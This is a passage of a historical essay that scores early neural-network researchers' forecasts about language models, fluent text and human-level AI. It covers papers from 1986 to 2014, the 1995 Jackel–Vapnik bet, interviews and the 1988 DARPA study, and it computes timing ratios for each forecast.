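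The paper gives much less support to the idea that Hinton had language models in mind. He had the network predict only the last item of each fact as a shortcut. He would have preferred a network that could fill in any missing part, but it would have been larger and slower to train. When a question had several right answers, he wanted the network to list them all, whereas a language model gives each possible next word a probability. He also trained the network on isolated facts, not running text.

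Hinton discussed natural language mainly in a footnote. He observed that words are like the network's inputs because a word's form reveals very little about its meaning. Getting from form to meaning would take a far more complex process than his simulation, he wrote, since a word like "bank" is ambiguous and only the rest of the phrase or sentence can settle what it means. Today's language models do adjust each word's vector according to the words around it, but Hinton was describing what a solution would have to do and did not forecast that networks like his would provide it. He deserves credit for showing early that a network can learn its own representations of symbols, but he did not predict fluent text or general ability in the paper.

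### Early work on predicting text

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego who is not among the seven pioneers, moved from isolated facts to sentences in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). He was studying how a learner might discover the structure of language, and he used a recurrent network, which feeds its own previous state back in as a kind of memory. With 150 hidden units, it learned to predict the next word in short artificial sentences made from 29 words. Its internal patterns came to separate nouns from verbs and living things from objects, although Elman had not labelled any of the words. This was better evidence that predicting words can produce useful word representations than the family trees had been.

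A year later, in *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, Schmidhuber advised training a network to predict its next input from the previous ones, "No matter what your final goals are". This now looks like a recipe for language models. Only the inputs that the network failed to predict would go on to a second network, which would have a much shorter sequence to learn from. Schmidhuber deserves some credit for recommending prediction as preparation for any task, but he recommended it as a way to shorten sequences. That is a much weaker claim than saying that a network could acquire general abilities by predicting text.

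He then applied prediction to text in order to compress files. A good predictor makes a good compressor because a file takes less space if likely characters get short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The ideal code for a character with probability *p* has a length of

−log₂ *p* bits

so a character that the predictor thought 50 percent likely costs one bit, and one that it thought had a chance of 1 in 1,000 costs about ten. To recover the text, the receiver runs an identical copy of the predictor.

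Schmidhuber and Heil, in *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, trained a network with 430 hidden units on 40 articles from a Munich newspaper. It saw five characters and predicted the sixth. A table of every six-character sequence from an 80-character alphabet would need 80⁶ entries, or about 262 billion, while the network had about 207,000 weights. The network shrank unseen articles from the same newspaper by a factor of 2.72, compared with 2.29 for gzip, the best standard program they tried. On another newspaper its lead over gzip was smaller (2.25 to 2.03), and it was about a thousand times slower.

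Schmidhuber and Heil correctly expected longer context, recurrent networks and faster hardware to improve their results, but the improvement they forecast was in compression. In *Sequential neural text compression* (1996), the journal version of the work, they wrote that they aimed to show that neural networks may be promising tools for lossless data compression.

### Bengio's neural language model

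The standard language models around 2000 predicted the next word by counting which words had followed the previous two or so in the training text. But most longer sequences never occur twice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words, so no collection of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, dealt with this by giving every word a learned vector of 30 to 100 numbers. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also makes a sentence about a dog running in a room more probable, even if nobody has ever written it. To predict a word, the network joined the vectors of the previous words into one long list *x* and gave every word *i* in the vocabulary a score *y_i*:

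*y* = *b* + *Wx* + *U* tanh(*d* + *Hx*)

P(next word is *i*) = e^(*y_i*) / Σ_j e^(*y_j*)

*W*, *U* and *H* are tables of weights, and *b* and *d* are adjustable constants. The second line turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusted the word vectors and the weights together.

Researchers score such models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Bengio and his co-authors first tested their network on the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts with about 1.2 million words. When they averaged its predictions with those of a three-word counting model, the perplexity was 252, compared with 312 for the best counting method. The network alone had 276. It also improved when it could see four previous words instead of two, while the counting methods gained almost nothing from the longer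 context. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the lead shrank to 109 against 117, and training took three weeks on 40 processors.

"A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" was the most clearly right of the pioneers' early papers about word representations. Bengio and colleagues expected neural language models to replace tables of counts, because the models' size grows linearly, not exponentially, with vocabulary and context length. They called for higher-capacity models, training on hundreds of millions of words, and inputs as long as a paragraph. They also thought that more meaningful word vectors would need large amounts of text. The field later moved in this direction.

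They also proposed adding information from dictionaries and grammars, but later language models mostly worked without it. They recognised that one vector was not enough for an ambiguous word and were working on giving such words a separate vector for each sense. Later designs instead solved the problem by changing a word's vector to suit its context, which is close to what Hinton, in his footnote, had said a solution would need to do.

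The pioneers meant their language models to be used for speech recognition, translation and searching for information. In these systems, a language model was one of several components and helped another program choose between candidate sentences. The pioneers did not discuss using the models to write text, although anyone can generate text with such a model by repeatedly picking a next word from its probabilities.

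### One network for several tasks

Collobert and Weston's *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2008) came closer to the idea that a network can learn something generally useful from plain text. The two worked at NEC Labs in the United States and were not among the seven pioneers. They trained one convolutional network on several tasks at once, such as labelling parts of speech, finding names and working out who did what to whom. Most of the tasks needed hand-labelled examples, but language modelling used unlabelled text. Because the tasks shared weights, learning the language model improved the network's performance on the others.

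Collobert and Weston's language model learned to tell real stretches of text from ones whose middle word had been replaced with a random one, rather than to predict the next word. The other tasks were narrow, and each still needed its own labelled data. Even so, Collobert and Weston had shown that learning from raw text could help with different language tasks, which was an important part of what made later language models so useful.

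### Fluent text came as a surprise

In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), working in Toronto, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and a collection of machine learning papers, and used a trained network to generate text. In an ordinary recurrent network, the current character only adds something to the network's state. They changed the design so that each character selected its own weights for updating that state. They gave the example of "fix" and "break", which can both take "-ing". If the network's state records that it has just read a verb and the current character is "i", the next is likely to be "n", but neither clue is much use by itself.

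Each network had 4.9 million weights and took about five days to train on eight graphics processors. On Wikipedia text, the network needed 1.60 bits per character, compared with 1.66 for the best previous method that used a single character model. A compression program that mixed many hand-picked models did better, at 1.51.

The researchers then used the network to generate text, and wrote that "to our surprise" the results had a good deal of high-level linguistic structure. The network used a large vocabulary, invented believable names and closed brackets it had opened 30 characters earlier. Given "The meaning of life is", it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and soon drifted into nonsense about forests and Jewish cities. This was the most intriguing of up to ten samples. Another test was to put seven shuffled words from *Anna Karenina* back in order. The network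 chose the right one of the 5,040 possible orders 34 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the older method.

Sutskever and Hinton were two of the people most hopeful about neural networks, but their surprise is good evidence that as late as 2011 they had not expected a network to write even this well.

The pioneers came closest to predicting general ability in the same paper. Sutskever and colleagues reasoned that a model can improve at first by learning shallow patterns, such as "milk" often following "cow", but that beyond a certain point it can improve only by understanding the text more deeply. "More speculatively", they added, the best possible compression of text would require understanding "equivalent to intelligence", a phrase they credited to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. So two of the pioneers knew the argument and thought it worth printing, but they took it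 from someone else. The practical benefits they listed were better file compression and easier computer use for people with physical disabilities.

"Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks", a 2011 paper by Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton, ended with a forecast about networks with millions of units and billions of connections. With networks that large, "it is possible that brute force alone would be sufficient" to reach a higher standard, though they noted that this would take much more computing power. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, wrote whole paragraphs of mostly coherent prose. The three were right about the direction and the importance of size, a belief that Hinton has since credited more to Sutskever than to himself. However, the larger models were not recurrent and did not use the special training method that the paper promoted. The forecast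 was also cautious, since it concerned only language modelling and described the improvement only as possible.

Graves, also in Toronto, followed in 2013 with *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, which described a network of about 21 million weights. He used the long short-term memory network that Schmidhuber had developed with Hochreiter, and showed that this type of network could produce both text and realistic handwriting "simply by predicting one data point at a time". By then it was no longer surprising that a network could write, though the text still made little sense beyond a few sentences.

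In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all at Google, used a pair of recurrent networks to translate English into French. The first compressed an English sentence into a single vector, and the second produced the translation from that vector word by word. Five such pairs combined scored 34.8 on a standard measure of similarity to human translations, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system. The researchers predicted that further work would improve the accuracy and that the method would probably do well on other problems that require turning one sequence into another. Both predictions came true, and the second was broad, since almost any question and its answer can be written as two sequences. But the researchers expected to train a network on examples of each task, and they did not predict that a network trained only to continue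 text would learn to translate.

These networks were all far smaller than GPT-3, and some later models have more than a trillion weights. The first three totals below follow from the layer sizes.

| Network | Weights | Training data | GPT-3 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 1986 | 576 | 100 facts | 300 million |
| Schmidhuber and Heil, 1994 | 207,000 | 40 newspaper articles | 850,000 |
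| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | 11.9 million | 14 million words | 15,000 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | 4.9 million | 100 million characters or more | 36,000 |
| Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014 | 384 million | 12 million pairs of sentences | 460 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion word fragments | 1 |

The gap in scale helps explain why the researchers wrote so little about general ability. A researcher in 2003 whose network took three weeks to train on five passes through 14 million words could not test the effect of thousands of times more data and computing power.

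### Who connected text prediction with intelligence

The clearest early statements came from people who worked on compression. Matt Mahoney, an American computer scientist, argued in 1999 that text compression could serve as a test for artificial intelligence. The online note *Compression* summarises his view that compressing text well amounts to predicting it well, which requires a compressor to learn features of the language.

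Mahoney's argument starts from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer passes if a judge who exchanges messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Suppose a program knew exactly how probable every possible human conversation was. If the conversation so far is *x*, the program could calculate the probability of any reply *y* as

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*xy*) / P(*x*)

where *xy* is the conversation with that reply added. If it then chose replies with those probabilities, they would be just like the replies people give, and the judge would have nothing to go on. A perfect predictor of text would therefore pass Turing's test.

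This is close to how chatbots work, and it makes Mahoney's statement the most direct early one that predicting text could be enough for intelligent conversation. But his argument is about a perfect predictor, so it doesn't establish how capable an imperfect one would be, or whether people could build one good enough to matter. Mahoney's *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (2000) reports that in 1996 a program which combined counts of three-word sequences with associations such as "fire" and "heat" had reached about 1.23 bits per character on the *Wall Street Journal*. The Toronto network of 2011 needed 1.47 on the *New York Times*. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the two newspapers are not equally predictable, but a program can evidently get a low score without understanding much of the text.

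In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, because he thought better compression required more intelligence. He was right that prediction and ability would improve together, but the prize's rules penalised large networks, the approach that later succeeded. The rules count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, since entrants could otherwise hide the text inside the program. A network's weights are part of that program. At two bytes each, GPT-3's weights would fill 350 gigabytes, 3,500 times the size of the original text. A year after GPT-3, a winner received €9,000 for an improvement of 1.13 percent, according to Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Winner Achieves Milestone for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2021). Schmidhuber and Heil had left the weights out of their count, reasoning that sender and receiver would install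 the network once and use it for every file.

Both men had some connection to the pioneers. Mahoney built his neural compressor on Schmidhuber and Heil's method, and Hutter had worked at Schmidhuber's institute in Switzerland, where he supervised Legg's doctorate. In the papers compared here, though, the pioneers mostly contributed techniques, while Mahoney and Hutter explained what very good text prediction would mean. Even the 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton did not identify next-word prediction as the way to general ability.

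| Who and when | Learned word representations | Fluent text | General ability from predicting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 1986 | Showed the principle with people and relationships | No prediction | No prediction |
| Elman, 1990 (not one of the seven) | Showed it with a small artificial language | No prediction | No prediction |
| Schmidhuber, 1991 | No prediction | No prediction | Recommended prediction as preparation for any goal |
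| Schmidhuber and Heil, 1994–96 | No prediction | No prediction | Expected better compression only |
| Mahoney, 1999 (not one of the seven) | Not his main concern | Implied by his argument | Yes, for a perfect predictor |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | Yes, and right about the need for more text | No prediction | No prediction |
| Hutter, 2006 (not one of the seven) | Not his main concern | Not his main concern | Yes, but his prize favoured small programs |
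| Collobert and Weston, 2008 (not among the seven) | Yes | No prediction | In part: raw text helped with several narrow tasks |
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | Already established | Surprised by it, then thought larger networks might do better | Repeated Hutter's argument as speculation |
| Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014 | Already established | Expected better translations | Expected one method to suit many tasks, with training for each |

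## Dated forecasts in interviews, public questions and a 1995 wager

The pioneers rarely put dates in their papers. They gave dates more freely when a journalist or a member of the public asked, and in 1995 two researchers who worked with LeCun and Bengio wrote dates into a bet. These remarks are the best evidence of how long the pioneers thought success would take, but they need some care because people don't always think hard about a number they give on the spot, and reporters choose which words to print.

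### The bet between Jackel and Vapnik

Larry Jackel headed a research group at Bell Labs in the 1990s. According to Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, LeCun, Bengio and Bottou worked in it with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of the support vector machine, a rival to neural networks. Guyon, who considers the 1991 invention of the support vector machine her most important contribution, remembers the group as stimulating and competitive.

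Hinton showed the document that records the bet in his 2012 online course. The slides, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, label it simply a "historical document". As Hinton described the terms, there were two bets:

- **Theory by 2000.** Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. The explanation had to be theoretical, with conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that there would be no such explanation, and added that if he found it himself he would win anyway.
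- **Extinction by 2005.** Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind.

A bound here means a guarantee about examples that the network has never seen. Vapnik had helped to develop the best-known ones. Suppose a learning machine gets a fraction *R* of its *n* training examples wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples is no higher than

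*R* + √( [*h* (ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) − ln(δ/4)] / *n* )

where *h* is the machine's capacity, roughly the largest number of examples it could sort correctly however somebody chose to label them. If *h* is small compared with *n*, the square root is close to zero and the guarantee is useful. If *h* is as large as *n*, the square root is already about 1.3, and the guarantee is worthless because no error rate can exceed 1. A neural network's capacity generally grows with its number of weights, and big networks often have more weights than training examples. AlexNet had 50 weights for every training picture. This kind of bound could not explain why such a network worked, so Jackel was betting that somebody would find a better kind within five years.

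Jackel lost the bet. When Hinton discussed it in 2012, 17 years after it was made, there was still no such theory, so the timing ratio was at least 17 ÷ 5, or 3.4. In *Yann Response*, LeCun later answered a critic who had accused the field of "alchemy". He conceded that theory had not caught up with practice, but he thought this was the normal order, since the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

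Vapnik lost as well. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes several successes from just before the deadline. In 2003 a convolutional network trained with backpropagation, without unsupervised pretraining, set a record of 0.4 percent error on a standard test of handwritten digits, and an ordinary backpropagation network got 0.7 percent. Companies also used backpropagation to detect credit card fraud.

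But Vapnik had judged the trend well. According to the same survey, support vector machines and other non-neural methods dominated many commercial applications in the decade around 2000, and LeCun complained in his reply that machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years. Vapnik would have had a strong case if he had bet that most of his colleagues would lose interest in neural networks by 2005, instead of betting that everybody would.

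Hinton later attributed the failure of both bets to slow computers and small data sets, which he saw as a practical limit on neural networks rather than a theoretical one. Neither bet had mentioned computers or the supply of data. Jackel, an enthusiast but not one of the seven pioneers, had bet that researchers would come to understand neural networks, and the field succeeded without that understanding. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, wrote that deep learning's sudden advances after 2010 came "without any profound theoretical breakthrough".

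### A video that a machine can retell

In November 2014, Hinton answered questions from the public on Reddit, according to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014). He was already successful when he made his forecasts there, as AlexNet was two years old and he worked part-time at Google.

His most precise forecast was about video. According to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, he said he would be disappointed if in five years nothing could watch a YouTube video and "tell a story about what happened". This is a little less definite than an outright prediction, but it suggests he expected such a system, so it is fair to read it as a forecast for November 2019.

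Whether it came true depends on what counts as a story. On a loose reading, one correct sentence about a short clip is enough. Several research groups had networks that could do this by the end of 2015, producing sentences on the level of "a man is playing a guitar". That took about a year:

1 ÷ 5 = 0.2

On a strict reading, the system must follow an ordinary video lasting several minutes or more, whatever its subject, and connect the events in it. No system could do that in November 2019. Google's Gemini 1.5, announced in February 2024, could take in a 44-minute silent film and describe the plot. That was nine and a quarter years after the forecast:

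9.25 ÷ 5 = 1.85

The strict reading is closer to what Hinton said, since a caption is barely a story. By that reading, what he predicted probably arrived a little over four years late. That is respectable for a forecast about a task no machine could then do, and he was right about the direction, though he did not name a mechanism.

A forecast by Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who is not one of the seven, shows how much worse an expert could do at the time. In October 2014, Khatchadourian reports, Poggio said that describing the content of a picture would be one of the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine and would need at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". If that counts as a success, Poggio's ratio is below 0.01. He replied that the network had only associated objects with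 words and did not understand the picture, but added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong. His defence depends on reading his forecast strictly, while Hinton's best score depends on a loose reading. Hinton also had an advantage, because he answered the question shortly before Google announced its captioning network and may well have known about the work.

He named text and video as the most exciting areas for the next five years, and he was clearly right about text. The transformer appeared in 2017 and GPT-2 in 2019, both within that period, and language models then overtook vision as the centre of the field. But calling an area exciting is a weak forecast, and many people at Google were already working on translation by then.

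### Pooling, depth and reasoning

When asked for his most controversial opinion, Hinton said that pooling, a standard part of convolutional networks, was "a big mistake and the fact that it works so well is a disaster".

Hinton objected that pooling discards information about position. A pooling unit might cover a two-by-two block of positions and indicate that one of them contains an edge, without recording which. After four such layers, each output covers a 16-by-16 block of the original positions. Hinton thought a network needed the lost information to determine whether the parts of an object fit together, since two eyes and a mouth make a face only in the right arrangement.

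He proposed describing each shape by its pose, meaning its position, orientation and scale relative to the viewer. A small matrix can represent a pose and convert the viewer's coordinates into the shape's own. Groups of units that he called capsules would then check whether different parts imply the same pose for the whole. If the eye and the mouth imply the same pose for the face, there is probably a face. He admitted that he had published nothing on this yet because it didn't work well enough.

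Pooling did become less important. Many later vision networks use little of it, and the transformers that took over much of vision after 2020 split an image into patches and record each patch's position. But capsules never became a standard method. Hinton had found a real weakness, but the field did not need the remedy he backed. He gave no date or expected result, so this was a research commitment rather than a forecast. He acknowledged that such commitments have limited value as advice, telling a student that all good researchers will say the most promising direction is whatever they are currently working on.

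In another answer, he argued that the brain recognises objects and understands sentences in surprisingly few sequential steps, so artificial networks should do the same. But a year later, the 152-layer Microsoft network won the ImageNet contest.

He also used the brain to argue for learning without labels. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so

10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁹ = 100,000

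connections need setting for every second of life. Nobody receives labels at that rate, so most of the information must come from perception itself. This reasoning pointed him towards unsupervised learning, which was the right direction, but language models have not copied the brain's proportions. GPT-3 learned from nearly two fragments of text for each weight, whereas Hinton's brain has vastly more connections than experiences.

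DeepMind had just described the Neural Turing Machine, a network that can write to a separate memory and read from it, and that had learned a procedure for sorting. In his answer about reasoning, Hinton said this was the first time he had believed that deep learning would do "real reasoning in the not too distant future". So until late 2014, two years after AlexNet and almost thirty after the backpropagation paper, he had not expected neural networks to reason any time soon. His new belief was broadly right, though language models that work through problems step by step owe little to the Neural Turing Machine. "Not too distant" is too vague to calculate a timing ratio from.

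He was also suspicious of fluent text. He thought answering questions about pictures would make a better Turing test, because people read meaning into the replies of programs such as Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot that rearranged its users' words.

### LeCun's public answers

LeCun held a similar session on 15 May 2014, a few months after he took charge of AI research at Facebook. *reddit ama with yann lecun* (2014) lists research directions he found promising, including prediction-based methods for signals that unfold over time, but he gave no dates. The applications he named included language, especially translation, and video, the same two areas Hinton chose in November. He also wanted to combine learned features with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

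In an answer about Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur with his own theory of the brain, LeCun said everyone agreed that future AI systems would be hierarchical and would "use temporal prediction", but the difficulty was putting such ideas into practice. Today's language models have many layers and learn by predicting what comes next, so he was right about the direction and, in outline, the mechanism. He did not say that predicting text would be enough, and by his own account his colleagues shared the idea.

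LeCun also disagreed with Hinton about methods. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he called the Boltzmann machine a beautifully simple concept that "doesn't scale well", and said he hated sampling, the repeated random draws that it needs. He was right that it would not scale. He noted that Bengio's group was happy to use sampling and had concentrated on other kinds of unsupervised learning. All three men believed in learned features, but in 2014 they would have recommended different methods.

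LeCun made a clearer forecast in an interview reposted as *What can a Deep Learning system do* (2015). He said that unsupervised methods now worked, but that anybody could beat them by collecting more labelled data, so every industrial use of deep learning was supervised. He added, "But it won't be that way in the future." Within about five years, companies were building products on models trained mostly on unlabelled text. He was right about the direction, and the forecast was bolder than it looks, because all the commercial evidence then favoured labelled data.

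### Dates for human-level AI

Predicting success in speech or vision is a smaller claim than predicting human-level AI, and a researcher could expect the first soon while believing the second would never happen. The pioneers' authority today largely concerns human-level AI.

In 2015, Khatchadourian was profiling the philosopher Nick Bostrom for *The New Yorker* when he heard Bostrom and Hinton talking at the end of a Royal Society meeting in London. Hinton said AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070" and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." Neither man defined AI in the exchange, but Bostrom's subject was machines that match people and then surpass them.

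By "hopeless", Hinton was referring to how AI would be used, not whether it was possible. When Bostrom asked whether he meant that it would not be a cause for good, Hinton answered that political systems would use it to terrorize people. Asked why he did the research anyway, he said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He was also pessimistic about control, telling Khatchadourian that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He was therefore already making the central argument of his later warnings in 2015, though he thought the problem was at least 55 years away.

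That made Hinton more cautious than many of his colleagues. The median answer in Bostrom's recent poll of researchers was a 50 percent chance by 2050. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, told Khatchadourian there was a 25 percent chance by 2030 and a 10 percent chance it would never happen. Edward Feigenbaum, a retired Stanford professor, was more pessimistic than Hinton and said AI was "eons away".

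In the same year, Hinton was much more hopeful about a smaller goal. He told the *Guardian* in May 2015 that computers would have common sense within a decade. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about as well as people on some standard tests of common sense. By that measure, his forecast came true after 7.8 of the ten years. A stricter judge could call it late, because language models still made foolish mistakes in 2025. Either way, he was much closer than anyone who thought neural networks would never acquire common sense. In hindsight, it is odd that he expected common sense by 2025 but no human-level AI before 2070. He evidently thought a great deal of work would remain between the two.

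LeCun and Bengio forecast the outcome without naming a year. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun was asked how far AI would go and answered that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time", a forecast that can't be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* quotes Bengio as saying that in the foreseeable future he worried less about computers taking over than about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. It describes both him and LeCun as thinking advanced AI was far from imminent. MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) introduced an interview with Bengio by saying that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of computer science, though Bengio now warns about such machines himself.

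Legg is the exception. Around 2011, a year or so after he co-founded DeepMind and before AlexNet, he forecast human-level AI for about 2028. In *Present and future of AI*, Shakirov later called Legg's prediction optimistic, Hinton's much more moderate, and those of the deep learning researcher Andrew Ng very pessimistic. Ng thought human-level AI was ridiculously far off and that forecasts beyond five years were useless. Shakirov sided with the optimists. In an earlier version of his article, *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016), he gave a reasonably high probability to human-level AI within five to ten years.

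The date Legg forecast, 2028, is still two years away. His forecast has already aged better than most, since few people in 2011 would have taken that date seriously and many now do. But Legg, a former student of Hutter's, came to it from the theoretical study of intelligence, so his forecast does not show that the people who developed backpropagation and convolutional networks foresaw the same thing.

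### What Hinton still expected in 2016

Robinson's interview with Hinton, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, was published in late 2016, just after the period in question, but it helps connect his earlier forecasts to his later views. Hinton said that computers would eventually surpass the brain, one ability at a time, but that it might be "a very long time" before they understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people. He also thought it would probably be quite a long time before anyone needed to worry about machines taking over.

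The remark about jokes gives no number of years, so it gets no timing ratio. In 2022, less than six years later, Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* links this ability to his change of mind in its title, though Hinton said in the article that AI was still terrible at telling jokes, especially the punchline. Explaining a joke also falls short of understanding humour as well as people do, but he cannot have meant six years by "a very long time".

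In the same interview Hinton made a forecast that was both dated and numerical, and it came out well. Researchers then found it hard to train networks with more than about a billion weights, he said, and within five years they would be able to train a trillion. A thousandfold increase in five years means ten doublings, or one every six months. In January 2021 Google researchers described a language model with 1.6 trillion weights, about four years after the interview:

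4.1 ÷ 5 = 0.8

That model used only a small part of its weights for each word, as in Bengio's conditional computation. The largest ordinary networks companies had described by the end of 2021 had a little over half a trillion weights, so on a strict reading his forecast was somewhat early. It is still the best quantitative forecast any of the seven made, and it concerned scale, which his group had been increasing for years.

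He also speculated that although the brain has about a thousand trillion connections, a trillion weights might be enough to make a machine smarter than people if the learning rule used in artificial networks was better than the brain's. He combined this idea with his own forecast of a trillion weights by 2021 and still did not conclude that the danger was close.

His radiology forecast, from the same year, also postdates the period, and it ran late on its main date.

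### The change in Hinton's timeline

In 2023 Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly about AI. Goodyear writes in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* that Hinton had once thought AI would never surpass human intelligence, at least within our lifetimes. Only the qualifier about our lifetimes is accurate, since in 2016 Hinton had said it would happen eventually. In May 2023 he estimated, without much confidence, that AI smarter than people was five to 20 years away. His December 2024 window of 2028 to 2043 was in effect the same estimate.

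In nine years, therefore, his date moved forward by at least 27 years, and perhaps by more than 42:

2070 − 2043 = 27

2070 − 2028 = 42

Nobody can yet score either forecast, because AI smarter than people has no agreed date of arrival. If it is still missing in 2070, his answer of 2015 was the good one. But the two answers can't both be right, and they can be scored against each other. If the event falls inside his later window, it will have taken 13 to 28 years from 2015, and the ratio for "no sooner than 2070" will be at most

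13 ÷ 55 = 0.24 to 28 ÷ 55 = 0.51

Legg's forecast, measured against the same window, would get between 17 ÷ 17 = 1 and 32 ÷ 17 = 1.9.

Hinton moved his forecast much earlier after seeing systems do things he had not expected, even though the change made his life's work look more dangerous. By June 2024, he wanted companies to spend 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). His willingness to change his mind is a reason to take his present reasoning seriously, but it does not show foresight, because anyone who relied on his dates in 2015 would have planned for half a century of little disruption.

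He also erred in both directions. He was too optimistic about video and radiology and, if his current view is correct, far too cautious about human-level AI. He was roughly right about common sense and the size of networks. His better forecasts covered five or ten years and concerned things his colleagues were already building.

In the table, a loose reading accepts the easiest version of the event and a strict reading demands the full one.

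| Who and when | Forecast | Years allowed | What happened | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackel, 1995 (not one of the seven) | A theory will explain why big backpropagation networks work | 5 | No such theory by 2012 | At least 3.4 |
| Vapnik, 1995 (not one of the seven) | Nobody will use such networks | 10 | People never stopped using them | None; direction wrong |
| Legg, about 2011 | Human-level AI in about 2028 | 17 | Not yet due | None yet |
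| LeCun, February 2014 | Intelligent machines will come | None given | Open-ended | None |
| LeCun, May 2014 | Future AI will use many layers and predict over time | None given | Language models do both | None; direction and mechanism right in outline |
| Poggio, October 2014 (not one of the seven) | Describing pictures needs at least 20 years of research | 20 or more | Google's captions appeared a month later | Loose: below 0.01; strict: disputed |
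| Hinton, November 2014 | A system will watch a video and tell its story | 5 | Single sentences by 2015; long videos in 2024 | Loose: 0.2; strict: 1.85 |
| Hinton, November 2014 | Real reasoning in the "not too distant future" | None given | Language models later worked through problems in steps | None; direction right |
| LeCun, 2015 | Industry will not stay with supervised learning | None given | Products built on models trained mostly on unlabelled text | None; direction right |
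| Hinton, May 2015 | Computers will have common sense | 10 | Near-human scores on some tests in 2023 | Loose: 0.8; strict: above 1 |
| Hinton, 2015 | Human-level AI no sooner than 2070 | At least 55 | Unresolved | None yet |
| Hinton, 2016 | Networks with a trillion weights | 5 | 1.6 trillion in 2021, only partly active for each word | Loose: 0.8; strict: above 1 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Understanding jokes may take "a very long time" | None given | A language model explained jokes in 2022 | None; probably too cautious |
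| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 | Not yet due | None yet |

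## The DARPA neural network study of 1988 and its forecasts

Hinton gave most of his dates on the spot, in answer to questions, but the most carefully prepared forecast of the 1980s revival came from a large group. From October 1987 to February 1988, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States military, had the group assess whether neural networks deserved its support. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) reports the findings and, unlike most of the pioneers' papers, gives numbers with dates.

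### Who took part

Jasper Lupo, of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, commissioned the study after a call for position papers brought in almost 300. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had developed a learning rule for single-layer networks around 1960, directed it. Panel members flew around the country, interviewed hundreds of researchers and listened to about 250 presentations. They also heard from critics, including Minsky, whose talk was titled "Progress in Neural Networks?" The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panel what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and what other techniques could do the same job. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, people repeated his questions throughout the study.

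Some participants later became famous for related work. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who later shared a Turing Award for reinforcement learning, sat on the theory panel with Ronald Williams, who had co-written the 1986 backpropagation paper. Rumelhart and Hopfield helped to plan the research programme. Others are now better known for failed forecasts or businesses that declined. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who ran a company that sold neural network hardware, was on the simulation panel, and Tomaso Poggio, who made the 2014 forecast about describing pictures, was on the panel that assessed the technology. Larry Jackel, who later lost the bet with Vapnik, gave a talk about funding.

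Of the seven pioneers, only Sejnowski appears in the lists of panel members and speakers. Hinton's name appears next to the Boltzmann machine in a chart of the field's history. The others' absence from the lists is probably weak evidence of how Americans regarded them, since Widrow's team was short of time and looked mainly at work in the United States. Hinton had just moved to Toronto, and LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber, who were also abroad, had barely started their careers.

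The study is a forecast by enthusiasts, including one pioneer, and many of the participants stood to gain if DARPA spent more on neural networks. Widrow warned in his overview that extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the field. Sutton and Barto were not personally responsible for the study's hardware dates, because separate panels dealt with simulators and chips.

### Four working systems out of 77

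Researchers described 77 applications to the panels. Four were in use, or nearly so:

- Nestor, a company in Rhode Island, had a network that judged the risk of a loan about as well as the best human loan officer.
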